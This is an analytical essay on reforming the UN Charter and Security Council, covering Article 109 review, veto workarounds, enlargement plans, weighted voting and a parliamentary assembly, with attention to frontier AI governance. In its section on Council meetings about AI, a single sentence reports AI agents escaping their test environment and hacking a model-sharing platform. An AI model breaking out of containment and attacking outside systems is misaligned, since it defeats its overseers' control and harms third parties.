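The committee may still legally exist. In December 1967 the Assembly decided to keep it, and its chairman, Abdul Rahman Pazhwak of Afghanistan, had said that any member could ask the Secretary-General to convene it. The Secretary-General would then consult the members and call a meeting if they found it desirable. A single government could therefore raise the question formally without first finding 129 votes. Bellion-Jourdan suggests that Guterres's successor could revive the committee if members broadly support it. He is wary of asking the International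 Court of Justice whether the committee is still valid, because the case would cause delay, the court might rule that it is not, and a political choice would become a legal dispute.

A committee alone guarantees little, though. Colombia put suggestions for reviewing the Charter on the Assembly's agenda in 1969, and the UN has had a Special Committee on the Charter for decades. The Special Committee's report is on the agenda of the Assembly's *Sixth Committee (Legal)* again in 2026.

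### The campaign for a conference in 2030

A coalition of campaigners, former politicians and scholars is now trying to get governments to use Article 109. It formed in Nairobi in May 2024 as the UN Charter Reform Coalition, later renamed itself Article 109, and launched formally in New York on 22 September 2025, during the Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. The Global Challenges Foundation, which describes the launch in *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025), is one of the coalition's funders and also commissioned Rhodes and Kemp's survey. Democracy Without Borders reported that the speakers, who included former prime ministers Helen Clark of New Zealand and Alexander De Croo of Belgium, cited war, climate change and the uncontrolled spread of AI as signs that the present system is failing.

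The coalition hasn't published a finished text that it wants states to adopt. It lists subjects that a conference could discuss, from deleting the "enemy state" clauses to adding environmental protection, reforming the Security Council and creating a parliamentary assembly or a climate council. Its published timetable has four stages:

- in 2026, a group of friendly governments attracts more supporters;
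- in 2027, the General Assembly votes to call a conference;
- from 2028 to 2030, states prepare for it and consult the public;
- in 2030, the conference begins, alongside the talks on what should follow the Sustainable Development Goals.

Several governments have called for a conference, including Brazil, India and South Africa, which did so jointly in November 2024. Haner, who supports the campaign, writes that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed Article 109 at the Assembly in September 2025, and that Romania called for its use there in the early summer of 2026. Cameroon's ambassador has praised the article as a path that no state can veto. Germany has shown interest without committing itself, calling the initiative interesting when Andorra questioned candidates for the Security Council about revising the Charter. Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, promised in 24.kg's *We will propose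 fundamental changes to UN Charter* that his country would submit its own amendments in September 2026, but neither that promise nor Japan's request is a call for a conference.

Former leaders are easier to recruit. In 2026 the Club de Madrid, a forum of past presidents and prime ministers, endorsed a Charter review under Article 109, according to the Article 109 coalition (2026). In 2022 Guterres appointed an advisory board chaired by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. The board recommended that the Summit of the Future announce a conference on reforming the Security Council, but the summit did not do so.

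The vote needs 129 governments, and only six have a clear position. None of the six is a permanent member of the Security Council. Haner also points out that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025, which would be more than enough if they all wanted a conference. But supporting reform in general does not commit a government to supporting a conference, and some of the 148 may only want to cut the secretariat's costs.

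In November 2026 the campaign was at an early stage. Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, thinks the idea has returned to mainstream diplomacy. But in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, Ryan (2026) was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork, months before the year in which the coalition wants its vote. If the conference opened in 2030 and agreed on a text immediately, and ratification took as long as it did for earlier amendments, the new Charter would take effect in about 2032. The date would almost certainly be later, because the conference would be negotiating the whole Charter.

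The great powers have shown little interest in amending the Charter. In May 2026 China held a Security Council debate on upholding it. Daily Sabah's *Russia slams US for violating UN obligations over denied visa* reports that China's foreign minister called for the Charter to be reinvigorated, while Russia's ambassador accused the countries defeated in 1945 of looking for pretexts to rewrite the outcome of the war. Both governments prefer to present themselves as the Charter's defenders. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration on peace. *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform* (Ryan, 2026) notes that commentators compared the meeting with Yalta, where the leaders of three powers settled the plan for the UN in February 1945. The comparison may be premature, but it shows why smaller states might want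 a forum where each has a vote.

### Whether a new Charter would be worse

Some critics of the present Charter would still rather not reopen it. They fear the result could be worse, because governments trust one another so little that they might weaken rules they would not agree to today, such as the general ban on using force. PeaceVoice's *Breathing New Life into the UN Charter* calls this the most common argument against updating the Charter.

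The coalition answers that the old Charter stays in force until a new one is ratified. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* relies on the same safeguard. It protects well against any change that a permanent member, or 65 other states, would refuse to ratify. But the same ratification requirements also block improvements, so campaigners cannot present them as a strong protection against bad changes and only a weak obstacle to good ones.

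The safeguard is less reliable if the great powers agree. They could draft a text that gave each of them more freedom to act in its own region, then press their allies and debtors to accept it. No permanent member would veto it. Smaller states could still block the text if 65 of them held out, though doing so would hurt some of them. The governments at San Francisco had a similar fear of great powers acting together.

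A conference could also do damage without amending the Charter, because governments might use it to announce that they no longer accept rules they now at least pretend to respect. The ratification requirement would not prevent this, since it applies only to amendments.

Bellion-Jourdan takes no position on whether states should review the Charter, but he responds to the fear that a review would produce a worse one by proposing ways to negotiate. He recommends telling all 193 governments at the start that the outcome is not fixed, and asking what they need from the process before anyone discusses the content. Diplomats would meet confidentially without country nameplates, so that they could explain their fears instead of repeating official positions. Small groups chosen at random would work through possible futures together, which would separate governments from their usual allies. He also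 suggests simulation games in which participants convene an imaginary conference.

Governments that distrust how an agreement was negotiated may refuse to support it. At the opening of the Summit of the Future, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future from the floor, complaining that states had never sat down together to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph. The African states moved to take no action on the amendment and won the vote. The Pact survived, but Russia dissociated itself from it, which led to disputes in later negotiations over whether to mention the Pact at all. Better talks might have avoided some of this, but Russia may have objected to the content and used the procedure as a pretext.

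Bellion-Jourdan has chaired sessions without nameplates, and his account of them is believable. But he gives no example of such methods persuading a great power to give up something as valuable as the veto. His advice is also in tension with the coalition's position that a two-thirds vote is enough, which prevents a few states from blocking a conference's action. He wants states to aim for consensus in both the Assembly and the Council, even before the conference meets. That would reassure nervous governments, but it would also give each of them a way to delay.

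The coalition adds that waiting for a better moment is futile, because governments have used bad timing as an excuse since 1955 and the political mood will have changed by the time a conference meets. The point about excuses is fair, but relying on a change in mood is risky because the mood could get worse.

Ryan accepts that the prospects for amendment are bleak but argues for a conference anyway, because it would give the wider membership a formal place to say which changes it wants and put the permanent members under public pressure to respond. The bleak prospects are also a better answer to the fear of a worse Charter than the promise of good procedure, because they apply to bad amendments too. A conference could still cause a public quarrel over existing rules, and governments would spend several years on a process that probably won't change the text.

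Whether that would be worth the effort depends on whether pressure changes what the permanent members do. The coalition cites the treaty banning landmines, which other states negotiated without the major powers' support. But the states that stayed outside a similar treaty on nuclear weapons or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) might be the ones that mattered most. Ryan thinks reformers can realistically expect a conference, at most, to change how the permanent members use their powers under the existing Charter. Governments can already press for that change in the General Assembly without calling a conference.

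## Changing UN practice without amending the Charter

Article 23 of the Charter still names the Soviet Union and the Republic of China as permanent members of the Security Council, although the government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991. States have also made larger changes without amending the Charter. They have altered how the Council votes, sent soldiers on missions the Charter's drafters did not foresee, and treated a disease as a threat to world peace. Reformers who cannot get the 129 ratifications needed for an amendment can hope for more changes of this kind. These are much quicker than an amendment, though the permanent members can still block most of the important ones.

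### An abstention is not a veto

The Security Council can adopt a substantive decision even if a permanent member abstains. Article 27 of the Charter, read literally, would prevent this, because it requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" and a member that abstains has not concurred. The Council has followed this practice since 1946, when a resolution about Franco's Spain passed despite the Soviet Union's abstention.

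South Africa later challenged the practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In 1970 the Council asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. This is the only advisory opinion the Council has ever requested, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by the research organisation Security Council Report. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. In 1971 the court disagreed, finding the practice lawful because the Council's members, including the permanent ones, had consistently followed it and the UN's membership had generally accepted it.

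A permanent member can now abstain to let a decision through without endorsing it. In December 1973 the ten elected members passed Resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, with no permanent member voting for it. The practice has lasted because each permanent member keeps its veto and gains a third option. That option would be useful to a government that disliked a resolution on AI but did not want to be blamed for blocking it.

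### Ways around a deadlock

A permanent member can still block the Council by voting no instead of abstaining. In June 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and the Council was soon deadlocked. The United States and its allies then took the matter to the General Assembly, which adopted Resolution 377, *Uniting for Peace*, on 3 November 1950. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly is to take up the matter at once. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

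The Uniting for Peace procedure rests on Charter articles that let the General Assembly discuss peace and security and make recommendations, so the Assembly cannot use it to bind anyone. Any nine Security Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. A majority of Assembly members can also call an emergency session. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council and five sessions called by the Assembly. The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend force once, in 1951 over Korea, and scholars still dispute whether it was only confirming what the Council had already decided.

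Recommendations can have practical results if some states are ready to do the work. In November 2022 the emergency session on Ukraine recommended a register of the damage caused by Russia's invasion, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. The Assembly can also act without an emergency session. It now meets throughout the year, and regularly makes recommendations on matters before the Security Council despite the Charter's rule against doing so. In 2016 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, where vetoes had blocked the Security Council for years. It could create a similar body after a suspicious outbreak or a serious AI incident, although investigators would need a government's permission to enter laboratories or data centres in its territory.

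The most important result of Uniting for Peace was peacekeeping. When Israel invaded Egypt in October 1956, Britain and France, which were about to join the attack, vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw. The Council sent the crisis to the Assembly, where Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, proposed a UN force. Within days, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld submitted a plan and the Assembly created the UN Emergency Force to supervise the ceasefire.

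The Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Chapter VI covers peaceful settlement and Chapter VII covers enforcement, and Hammarskjöld is said to have placed the new force, sent to Egypt in 1956, in "Chapter six and a half". Its legal basis was consent, since Egypt accepted the troops and other countries volunteered them. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that its cost was a UN expense that members had to share. The Security Council later took over creating most missions, and the UN has now run more than seventy. This is the best precedent in the UN's history for gradual reform, because a major new function grew out of a recommendation in about a week. It also depended on the unusual luck that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the attack on Egypt to stop, so neither had a reason to obstruct the force.

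### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 by consensus. Its president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The Assembly needed no new power for this, because it controls its own meetings and may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter.

Liechtenstein led the negotiations, and 83 states sponsored the text, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Security Council Report gives some unflattering reasons why these three supported it. The text let them embarrass Russia, which had just vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. It would also affect them little, because the United Kingdom and France had not cast a veto since 1989, and many American vetoes protect Israel, a subject the Assembly already debated often.

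By the end of 2025 the rule had led to thirteen debates. Nine followed Russian vetoes, two of them joined by China, and four followed US vetoes. Vetoing states may speak first but do not have to explain themselves. All have chosen to speak, which is a small gain in openness. The number of vetoes has not fallen, and in 2024 permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986.

Three of the thirteen debates concerned weapons of mass destruction, and one of these shows how little a debate can do to counter a veto. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea's weapons programme. The Assembly debated the veto in April, but the panel still closed at the end of that month. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries later set up their own monitoring group outside the UN.

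### What counts as a threat to peace

Article 39 lets the Council decide what threatens the peace. In 1945 this mainly meant military threats. In January 1992 the Council's first summit of leaders declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace.

The Security Council made its widest use of this power so far in Resolution 1540, of April 2004. It found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened peace, and it ordered every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups making, acquiring or using them. It also required states to guard dangerous materials and control their export. No particular country or crisis prompted these duties, and they have no end date, so the Council was in effect making general law. India and Pakistan were among the states that objected to the Council's fifteen members legislating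 for all states.

The permanent members negotiated Security Council Resolution 1540 among themselves for months before showing it to the other members, and the Council adopted it unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour. More than 180 states have since reported to the committee that oversees it. But the committee has no inspectors and depends largely on what governments tell it, so the reports are better evidence that states have passed new laws than that their laboratories are secure.

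In Resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It had never described a disease that way before. About 130 states sponsored the resolution, which urged governments to send staff and supplies and to lift travel restrictions, but required nothing of them and did not invoke Chapter VII. The resolution helped make Ebola a concern for presidents as well as health ministers, though its own effect is hard to measure because the United States had announced a deployment of 3,000 troops two days earlier.

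COVID-19 was a harder test, and the Council did badly. It did not pass a resolution until July 2020, more than three months after the WHO declared a pandemic, because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the WHO. The resolution mostly called for ceasefires.

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a Security Council resolution asking the UN to consider climate risks in its conflict prevention work and the Secretary-General to report on them. Twelve members voted in favour, India voted against and China abstained. Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it would politicise a scientific and economic question. The draft would not have limited any country's emissions. A permanent member may therefore block even a mild text about a global risk to keep the subject away from the Council, and proposals on AI could meet the same resistance.

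### The meetings on AI

The Security Council has discussed AI fairly often since 2023. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the early meetings, including those held under the "Arria formula", which lets members invite speakers without holding an official session.

| Date | Host | Form and subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | First formal meeting on AI |
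| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting on hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | United States | Formal briefing on AI and peace |
| April 2025 | Greece, with France and South Korea | Arria-formula meeting on safe and inclusive AI |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate, with leaders attending |
| 2 September 2026 | Council members | Informal dialogue on AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
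| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI |

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor people, as ThePrint reported in *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Concern about catastrophic misuse grew later. In September 2025, Britain told the Council that AI could put new chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of hostile groups, according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

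The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, it took place two months after AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that the Council had authority over the subject because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

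The heads of three AI companies spoke at the UN meeting, as did Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

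The governments disagreed much more than the speakers they had invited. Britain and France wanted stronger rules. China's ambassador called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said the Council should share best practices and avoid "establishing a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for China's state news agency.

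RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development. None of the earlier meetings had created binding duties on AI either. The United States and China preferred to deal with each other directly, and reached a narrow agreement outside the Council on AI incidents.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Security Council's debates on AI still have some value, because states that keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" may slowly turn them into customary law. That seems optimistic for frontier AI. Custom forms when states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it, but a state that consistently objects while the rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, and the United States has been objecting. The paper is more persuasive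 about the Council's practical weaknesses. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI and has barely considered when AI might amount to a threat under Article 39. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body on AI, so the paper recommends regular briefings and better use of existing experts.

### A Resolution 1540 for AI or engineered pathogens

To adopt a binding resolution on AI, the Security Council would first have to make a finding under Article 39. It would then have to decide, under Chapter VII, what states must do, such as pass laws against helping non-state groups build biological weapons with AI. The resolution would also need to define the systems it covers and set up a committee to review national reports. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, and any seven of the fifteen members could block it by withholding their votes.

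The United States would be the most likely to veto a resolution, and Russia might too. But Resolution 1540 told governments to write and enforce their own laws and did not create a global regulator. That approach is closer to what Washington and Moscow said they wanted in September 2026. All five permanent members also have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, as they did in 2004. A narrow text along Amodei's lines could perhaps pass with one or two abstentions.

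States could begin regulating some AI models under Security Council Resolution 1540. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a government could add certain AI models to its list. This would not prevent a company from accidentally losing control of its own system. A new resolution limiting the training of such systems would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, and either country could veto it.

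A new resolution on engineered pathogens would be worth having if it added duties beyond those in Resolution 1540, such as safety standards for high-risk laboratories or a requirement that companies check orders for synthetic DNA. Inspections would be the hardest part to agree on. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against the proposal. Each side would probably suspect the other of wanting inspections for propaganda or spying.

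### Limiting the veto by practice

*Living with the Veto* assumes that the veto will survive for the foreseeable future and looks for ways to restrain it without amending the Charter. Switzerland, which paid for the study, belongs to a group of 27 states that campaigns for such restraint, but the study acknowledges that the campaign has achieved little.

Voluntary pledges have attracted the most support. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the idea, according to Security Council Report. Separately, 130 member states have signed a code of conduct that commits them not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France supports both pledges and Britain has signed only the code, while China, Russia and the United States, the three permanent members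 that still cast vetoes, have joined neither. Both pledges cover only atrocities, so they would not have prevented the veto of the climate resolution and would not prevent a veto of one on AI.

Another proposal would revive the rule in Article 27(3) of the Charter that parties to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement. Council members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found sixteen cases between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. Russia has voted on its own war in Ukraine. The legal scholar Akira Kato argues that the duty still binds because many states have objected to the violations. The 2024 Pact for the Future calls for full adherence to the rule.

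The Council's members would first have to agree on what counts as a "dispute" and who is a party to it. Security Council Report suggests that the Assembly could define these terms in a resolution or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Drafters could also cite Chapter VI explicitly, so that a party to a dispute could not claim that the duty to abstain did not apply. These steps might help with some wars, but they would do little to govern catastrophic risks. Binding rules on AI or pathogens would belong under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply, and a general law like Resolution 1540 has no parties to a dispute.

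The study also suggests keeping a public record of the "pocket veto", the threat of a veto that leads governments to weaken or abandon a draft before any vote. This modest idea is probably a good one. A draft on AI might well be abandoned this way, and the 2022 rule would not apply because nobody would have cast a veto. An outside research group could keep the record without the permanent members' permission, though it would have to rely on diplomats willing to talk.

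### When practice lacks consent

A practice adopted without amending the Charter can also end without an amendment. The 1956 UN force in Egypt needed Egypt's consent, which Egypt withdrew in May 1967. The troops left, and war with Israel broke out within three weeks. The Soviet Union and France thought the Assembly had no right to create such forces and refused to pay for them, even after the International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote in the Assembly. The other members avoided a confrontation by holding almost an entire session without formal votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped trying to enforce the penalty.

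Uniting for Peace also lost favour with Western governments after decolonisation ended their reliable majority in the Assembly, and the Council did not use the procedure between 1982 and 2022. If reformers design a way around the veto, their opponents will probably use it too.

Defenders of informal change can reply that written rules are not much safer. The duty to abstain is in the Charter, but Council members have mostly ignored it since the 1950s. A rule seems to be safe when the states able to break it would rather keep it, as with the practice on abstentions.

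For AI, the consent of the United States matters more than the legal form of a Security Council resolution. A Chapter VII resolution on frontier AI would bind the United States even if it abstained. But the resolution would affect American companies only if Congress or the president put its requirements into American law. If neither did, the United States could veto any attempt by the Council to enforce them.

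## Changing who has a say, from Council seats to future generations

Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with nearly 1.5 billion. India has no permanent seat on the Security Council, while France and the United Kingdom each have one with a veto. Governments have argued about the Council's membership for more than thirty years. Other proposals would change how the Assembly counts votes, bring in parliamentarians as well as diplomats, or appoint someone to speak for future generations.

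### Three plans for a larger Security Council

Most governments agree that the Council needs more members and that Africa has too few seats. They disagree about whether any new seats should be permanent and, if so, whether they should carry a veto.

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, want permanent seats on the Security Council and support one another's claims. Their plan, described in the Institute for Security Studies' *UN Security Council*, would enlarge the Council from 15 members to 25 or 26. Six of the new members would be permanent: two from Africa, two from Asia and the Pacific, one from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from the group of Western states. These six would get a veto only after a review 10 to 15 years later.

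Africa now has three elected seats on the Council. Since 2005, the African states have jointly called for at least two permanent seats and five elected ones, with the African Union choosing the countries to fill them. They would rather abolish the veto, but insist that new permanent members have it for as long as the present five do. In a statement to the negotiations, the African Group (2026) rejected "second-class" permanent membership and any substitute for permanent seats, such as longer or renewable terms.

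Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea, opposes any new permanent members. Many of its members are neighbours and rivals of the G4. According to the Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, the group proposes a Council of 27. It would add only elected seats, some with longer terms than others.

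| Plan | Total seats | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members | Supporters | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 25 or 26 | Six | Only after a review | Brazil, Germany, India, Japan | Uniting for Consensus; China, over Japan |
| African common position | 26 | At least two for Africa | Yes, while anyone has one | African states; many other developing countries | Uniting for Consensus |
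| Uniting for Consensus | 27 | None | No new vetoes | 12 to 14 members; 20 to 30 sympathetic states | G4; African Group |

The L.69, a group of developing countries that supports the African demands, wants a 27-seat Council, with 15 votes needed for a decision. The Arab Group wants a permanent seat, according to a UN report on an Assembly debate. A rotating seat for small island states is one of the few ideas with broad support, perhaps because it doesn't threaten anyone's candidate.

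### The talks in late 2026

The Assembly began formal negotiations on the Council's membership in 2009. On 28 July 2026 it carried them over to its next session. According to the UN's list, it had already done so seventeen times. India's ambassador compared the process to a soul passing through cycles of birth and death, with "no liberation in sight". States still have no draft text to negotiate.

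A detailed African proposal did emerge during the year, and the African Union's leaders endorsed it in February. The two ambassadors who chair the talks also suggested a compromise called "fixed regional seats", whose holders could stand for re-election, either a set number of times or indefinitely. The G4 (2026) replied that a seat a country can lose is still just an elected seat, and the African Group had already ruled out renewable terms. The compromise therefore appealed mainly to governments that did not want new permanent members.

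According to the transcript in the UN's *General Assembly* (2026), the G4 says 119 states supported enlarging both the permanent and the elected membership during the last session. The G4 complains that the chairs' summary doesn't reflect this majority, and Nigeria objects that it mentions only a "significant number" of delegations. But 119 is ten short of the 129 states needed to amend the Charter, and those states supported a principle that the G4 and the African states apply differently. A government can favour new permanent members and still refuse to vote for Japan or for an additional veto.

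Uniting for Consensus has been more successful than its numbers would suggest. The group and its sympathisers number at most about 44 states, well short of the 65 needed to block an amendment. They have relied on a rule that the talks should seek the widest possible agreement, which the G4 says the chairs treat as a demand for consensus at every step. They have also relied on at least one permanent member that is in no hurry for reform.

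That member is China, whose ambassador, Fu Cong, on 22 October opposed any early move to a single "consolidated model", text negotiations or a deadline, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He also rejected a step-by-step approach, a position that would rule out settling the African seats before the harder claims. China prefers rotating regional seats, which would give developing countries more places without making Japan or India permanent members.

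The other permanent members have not pushed hard either. The UN reported that Russia warned against "presenting the desirable as possible". France supports the African proposal, according to the African Union. The Mail & Guardian opinion piece *The UN wants reform — but who will surrender power?* (2026) said that Britain's September speech to the Assembly largely avoided the Council's membership and that the United States offered cuts to the UN rather than more representative institutions. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, intends to lead the negotiations, but his spokesperson had nothing specific to add when a reporter asked how he would speed them up, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026).

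### Whether a larger Council would handle catastrophes better

Enlarging the Security Council would not by itself make it easier for the Council to act against a catastrophic risk, because the five current permanent members would keep their vetoes under all three plans. The United States could still block rules on frontier AI, and Russia could still block another resolution on climate change.

New vetoes would make this worse. Suppose that each state with a veto has a 10 per cent chance of vetoing a given resolution, and that they decide independently. With five such states, the resolution avoids a veto about 59 per cent of the time. With eleven, the number under the G4 plan if all six new permanent members gained the veto, this falls to about 31 per cent. Whatever the odds, extra vetoes can never make a resolution easier to pass. Pakistan made much the same point in October, according to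 Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026), though it has an interest in keeping India from gaining a permanent seat.

The new members' views also matter. In 2004 India objected when the Council ordered every state to pass laws on weapons of mass destruction, and it voted against the 2021 climate resolution. So a reformer who wants the Council to legislate on global risks cannot assume that India would help.

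The better argument for enlarging the Council is that governments may work harder to carry out a rule if countries like theirs helped to write it. Resolution 1540 depends on about 190 governments writing and enforcing their own laws, and a rule on dangerous pathogens or AI models would too. African members might also insist that a resolution on laboratory safety come with money for laboratories, because many poorer states could not comply without it. Small island states would at least keep climate risks on the agenda.

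Adding seats to the Security Council could plausibly make it more legitimate, but the evidence is thin. The political scientist Ian Hurd argued in 2008 that reformers mostly assume this link and have not demonstrated it. A country that wins a seat may value the Council more, while the rival it defeated may value it less. Even a Council of 27 would exclude 166 of the UN's 193 member states at any given time. Enlargement is defensible on grounds of fairness, especially for Africa, which is the subject of much of the Council's work. But it would probably do little to reduce catastrophic risks, and it might increase them if it came with new vetoes.

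### Weighted votes in the Assembly

No state has a veto in the Assembly, but great powers are unlikely to let it make binding law while every state's vote counts equally. States with a small fraction of the world's people could outvote the rest. Weighted voting is meant to remove this objection by giving larger states more votes.

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a simple formula:

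W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is a state's share of all the votes. P is its share of the population of all member states, and C is its share of the UN's dues. M is the same for every member, 1/193 or about 0.52 per cent, and represents the legal equality of states. P, C and M each add up to 100 per cent across the membership, so W does too.

For the United States, the sum is 4.2 plus 22.0 plus 0.52, and dividing that by three gives a weight of 8.9 per cent. The table uses the UN's population estimates for 2025 and its scale of dues for 2025 to 2027.

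| State | Population share (%) | Share of dues (%) | Equal share (%) | Weight (%) | Compared with one state, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 8.9 | 17 times as much |
| China | 17.2 | 20.0 | 0.52 | 12.6 | 24 times as much |
| India | 17.8 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 6.5 | 12 times as much |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.17 | One third as much |

India has more people than China but would have about half its voting weight, because it owes much less in dues. Tuvalu's vote would be worth about a fortieth of India's, although India has roughly 150,000 times as many people. The formula counts dues owed rather than dues paid, so a government that withheld its payments would keep its votes unless the rules said otherwise.

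The five permanent members would together have about 26 per cent of the votes, too few to block a decision that needed two thirds. Other members might welcome this, but it would give the five a strong reason not to ratify the Charter amendment that the change requires.

Smaller states also have reason to oppose the proposal. A state would gain voting share only if the average of its population share and its dues share is more than 0.52 per cent. Fewer than 40 members are above that level, so more than 150 would have to accept a smaller share of the votes. They might do so if the Assembly gained real powers in return, because a third of a vote on binding law could be worth more than a full vote on recommendations. But they would be hard to persuade, because their loss would be certain and the value of the new powers would depend on the great powers obeying the Assembly's laws.

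Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, proposed a different solution, the "binding triad", which kept the three measures separate. An Assembly resolution would become binding only if the states voting for it accounted for a large enough majority of the members, of the world's population and of contributions to the UN's budget. The best-known version sets each majority at two thirds.

Hudson's rule makes decisions harder than Schwartzberg's, because a weak result on one measure cannot be made up on another. No single state could block a resolution, but fairly small groups could:

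- the United States and China owe 42 per cent of the dues, so together they could defeat the contributions test;
- China and India have 35 per cent of the population, so together they could defeat the population test;
- the 65 smallest members could defeat the test by number of states, although they have only about 1 per cent of the world's people.

Under Schwartzberg's formula, with the same two-thirds threshold, none of these groups could block anything alone. The United States and China would have about 21 per cent of the votes, and the 65 smallest states about 12 per cent.

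Hudson's version seems the better of the two for catastrophic risks. If the Assembly could bind the United States and China on frontier AI when both objected, it would pass rules that nobody could enforce. The triad would require the majority to win over at least one of them. The Assembly could still bind the United States if it were the only one of the two to object, so Washington would probably reject the triad.

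The European Union offers some evidence that governments can accept a rule of this kind. Its Council of ministers takes most decisions with the support of 55 per cent of the member states representing 65 per cent of the population. But those states had made law together for decades before they adopted the rule.

The Institute for Security Studies applies the same thinking to the Security Council, and would abolish both vetoes and permanent seats. States or groups of states that passed set thresholds of population, economic size and contributions would become "Global Powers" with three votes each, while elected members would have one. Decisions would need two thirds of the votes cast. To make this acceptable, the outgoing Council could list disputes on which the new one could not impose new enforcement measures for up to 30 years. The current permanent members would no doubt use the list to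 protect their own disputes. One of them might also list its AI industry or its nuclear weapons, which would leave the new Council weakest in areas where a catastrophe could begin.

Reformers can test weighted voting without an amendment. A research group could publish how each past Assembly vote would have gone under Schwartzberg's and Hudson's formulas. This would show governments what they stood to gain or lose, and whether the resolutions they cared about would have passed.

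### A parliament beside the Assembly

Weighted voting would still leave ambassadors in charge. Ambassadors speak for their governments, so voters who support the opposition have no voice at the UN. Since 2007, an international campaign has worked for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly. Lopez-Claros and colleagues include a similar advisory body in their plan.

Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly want it to grow in stages. In the first stage, the General Assembly would use its power under Article 22 of the Charter to create it as a subsidiary body. National parliaments would choose delegates from their own members, including the opposition, and larger countries would have more seats. The delegates would vote as individuals. They could question UN officials, hold hearings and send recommendations to the General Assembly. In the second stage, countries could choose to elect their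 delegates directly. Much later, an amendment to the Charter could give an elected chamber a share in making binding decisions.

The permanent members could not veto the first stage, though they could vote against it and refuse to send anyone. It might be useful fairly soon, because a committee of parliamentarians could publicly question the head of an AI company or a laboratory safety official, then raise the answers in their own parliaments, where they vote on laws and budgets.

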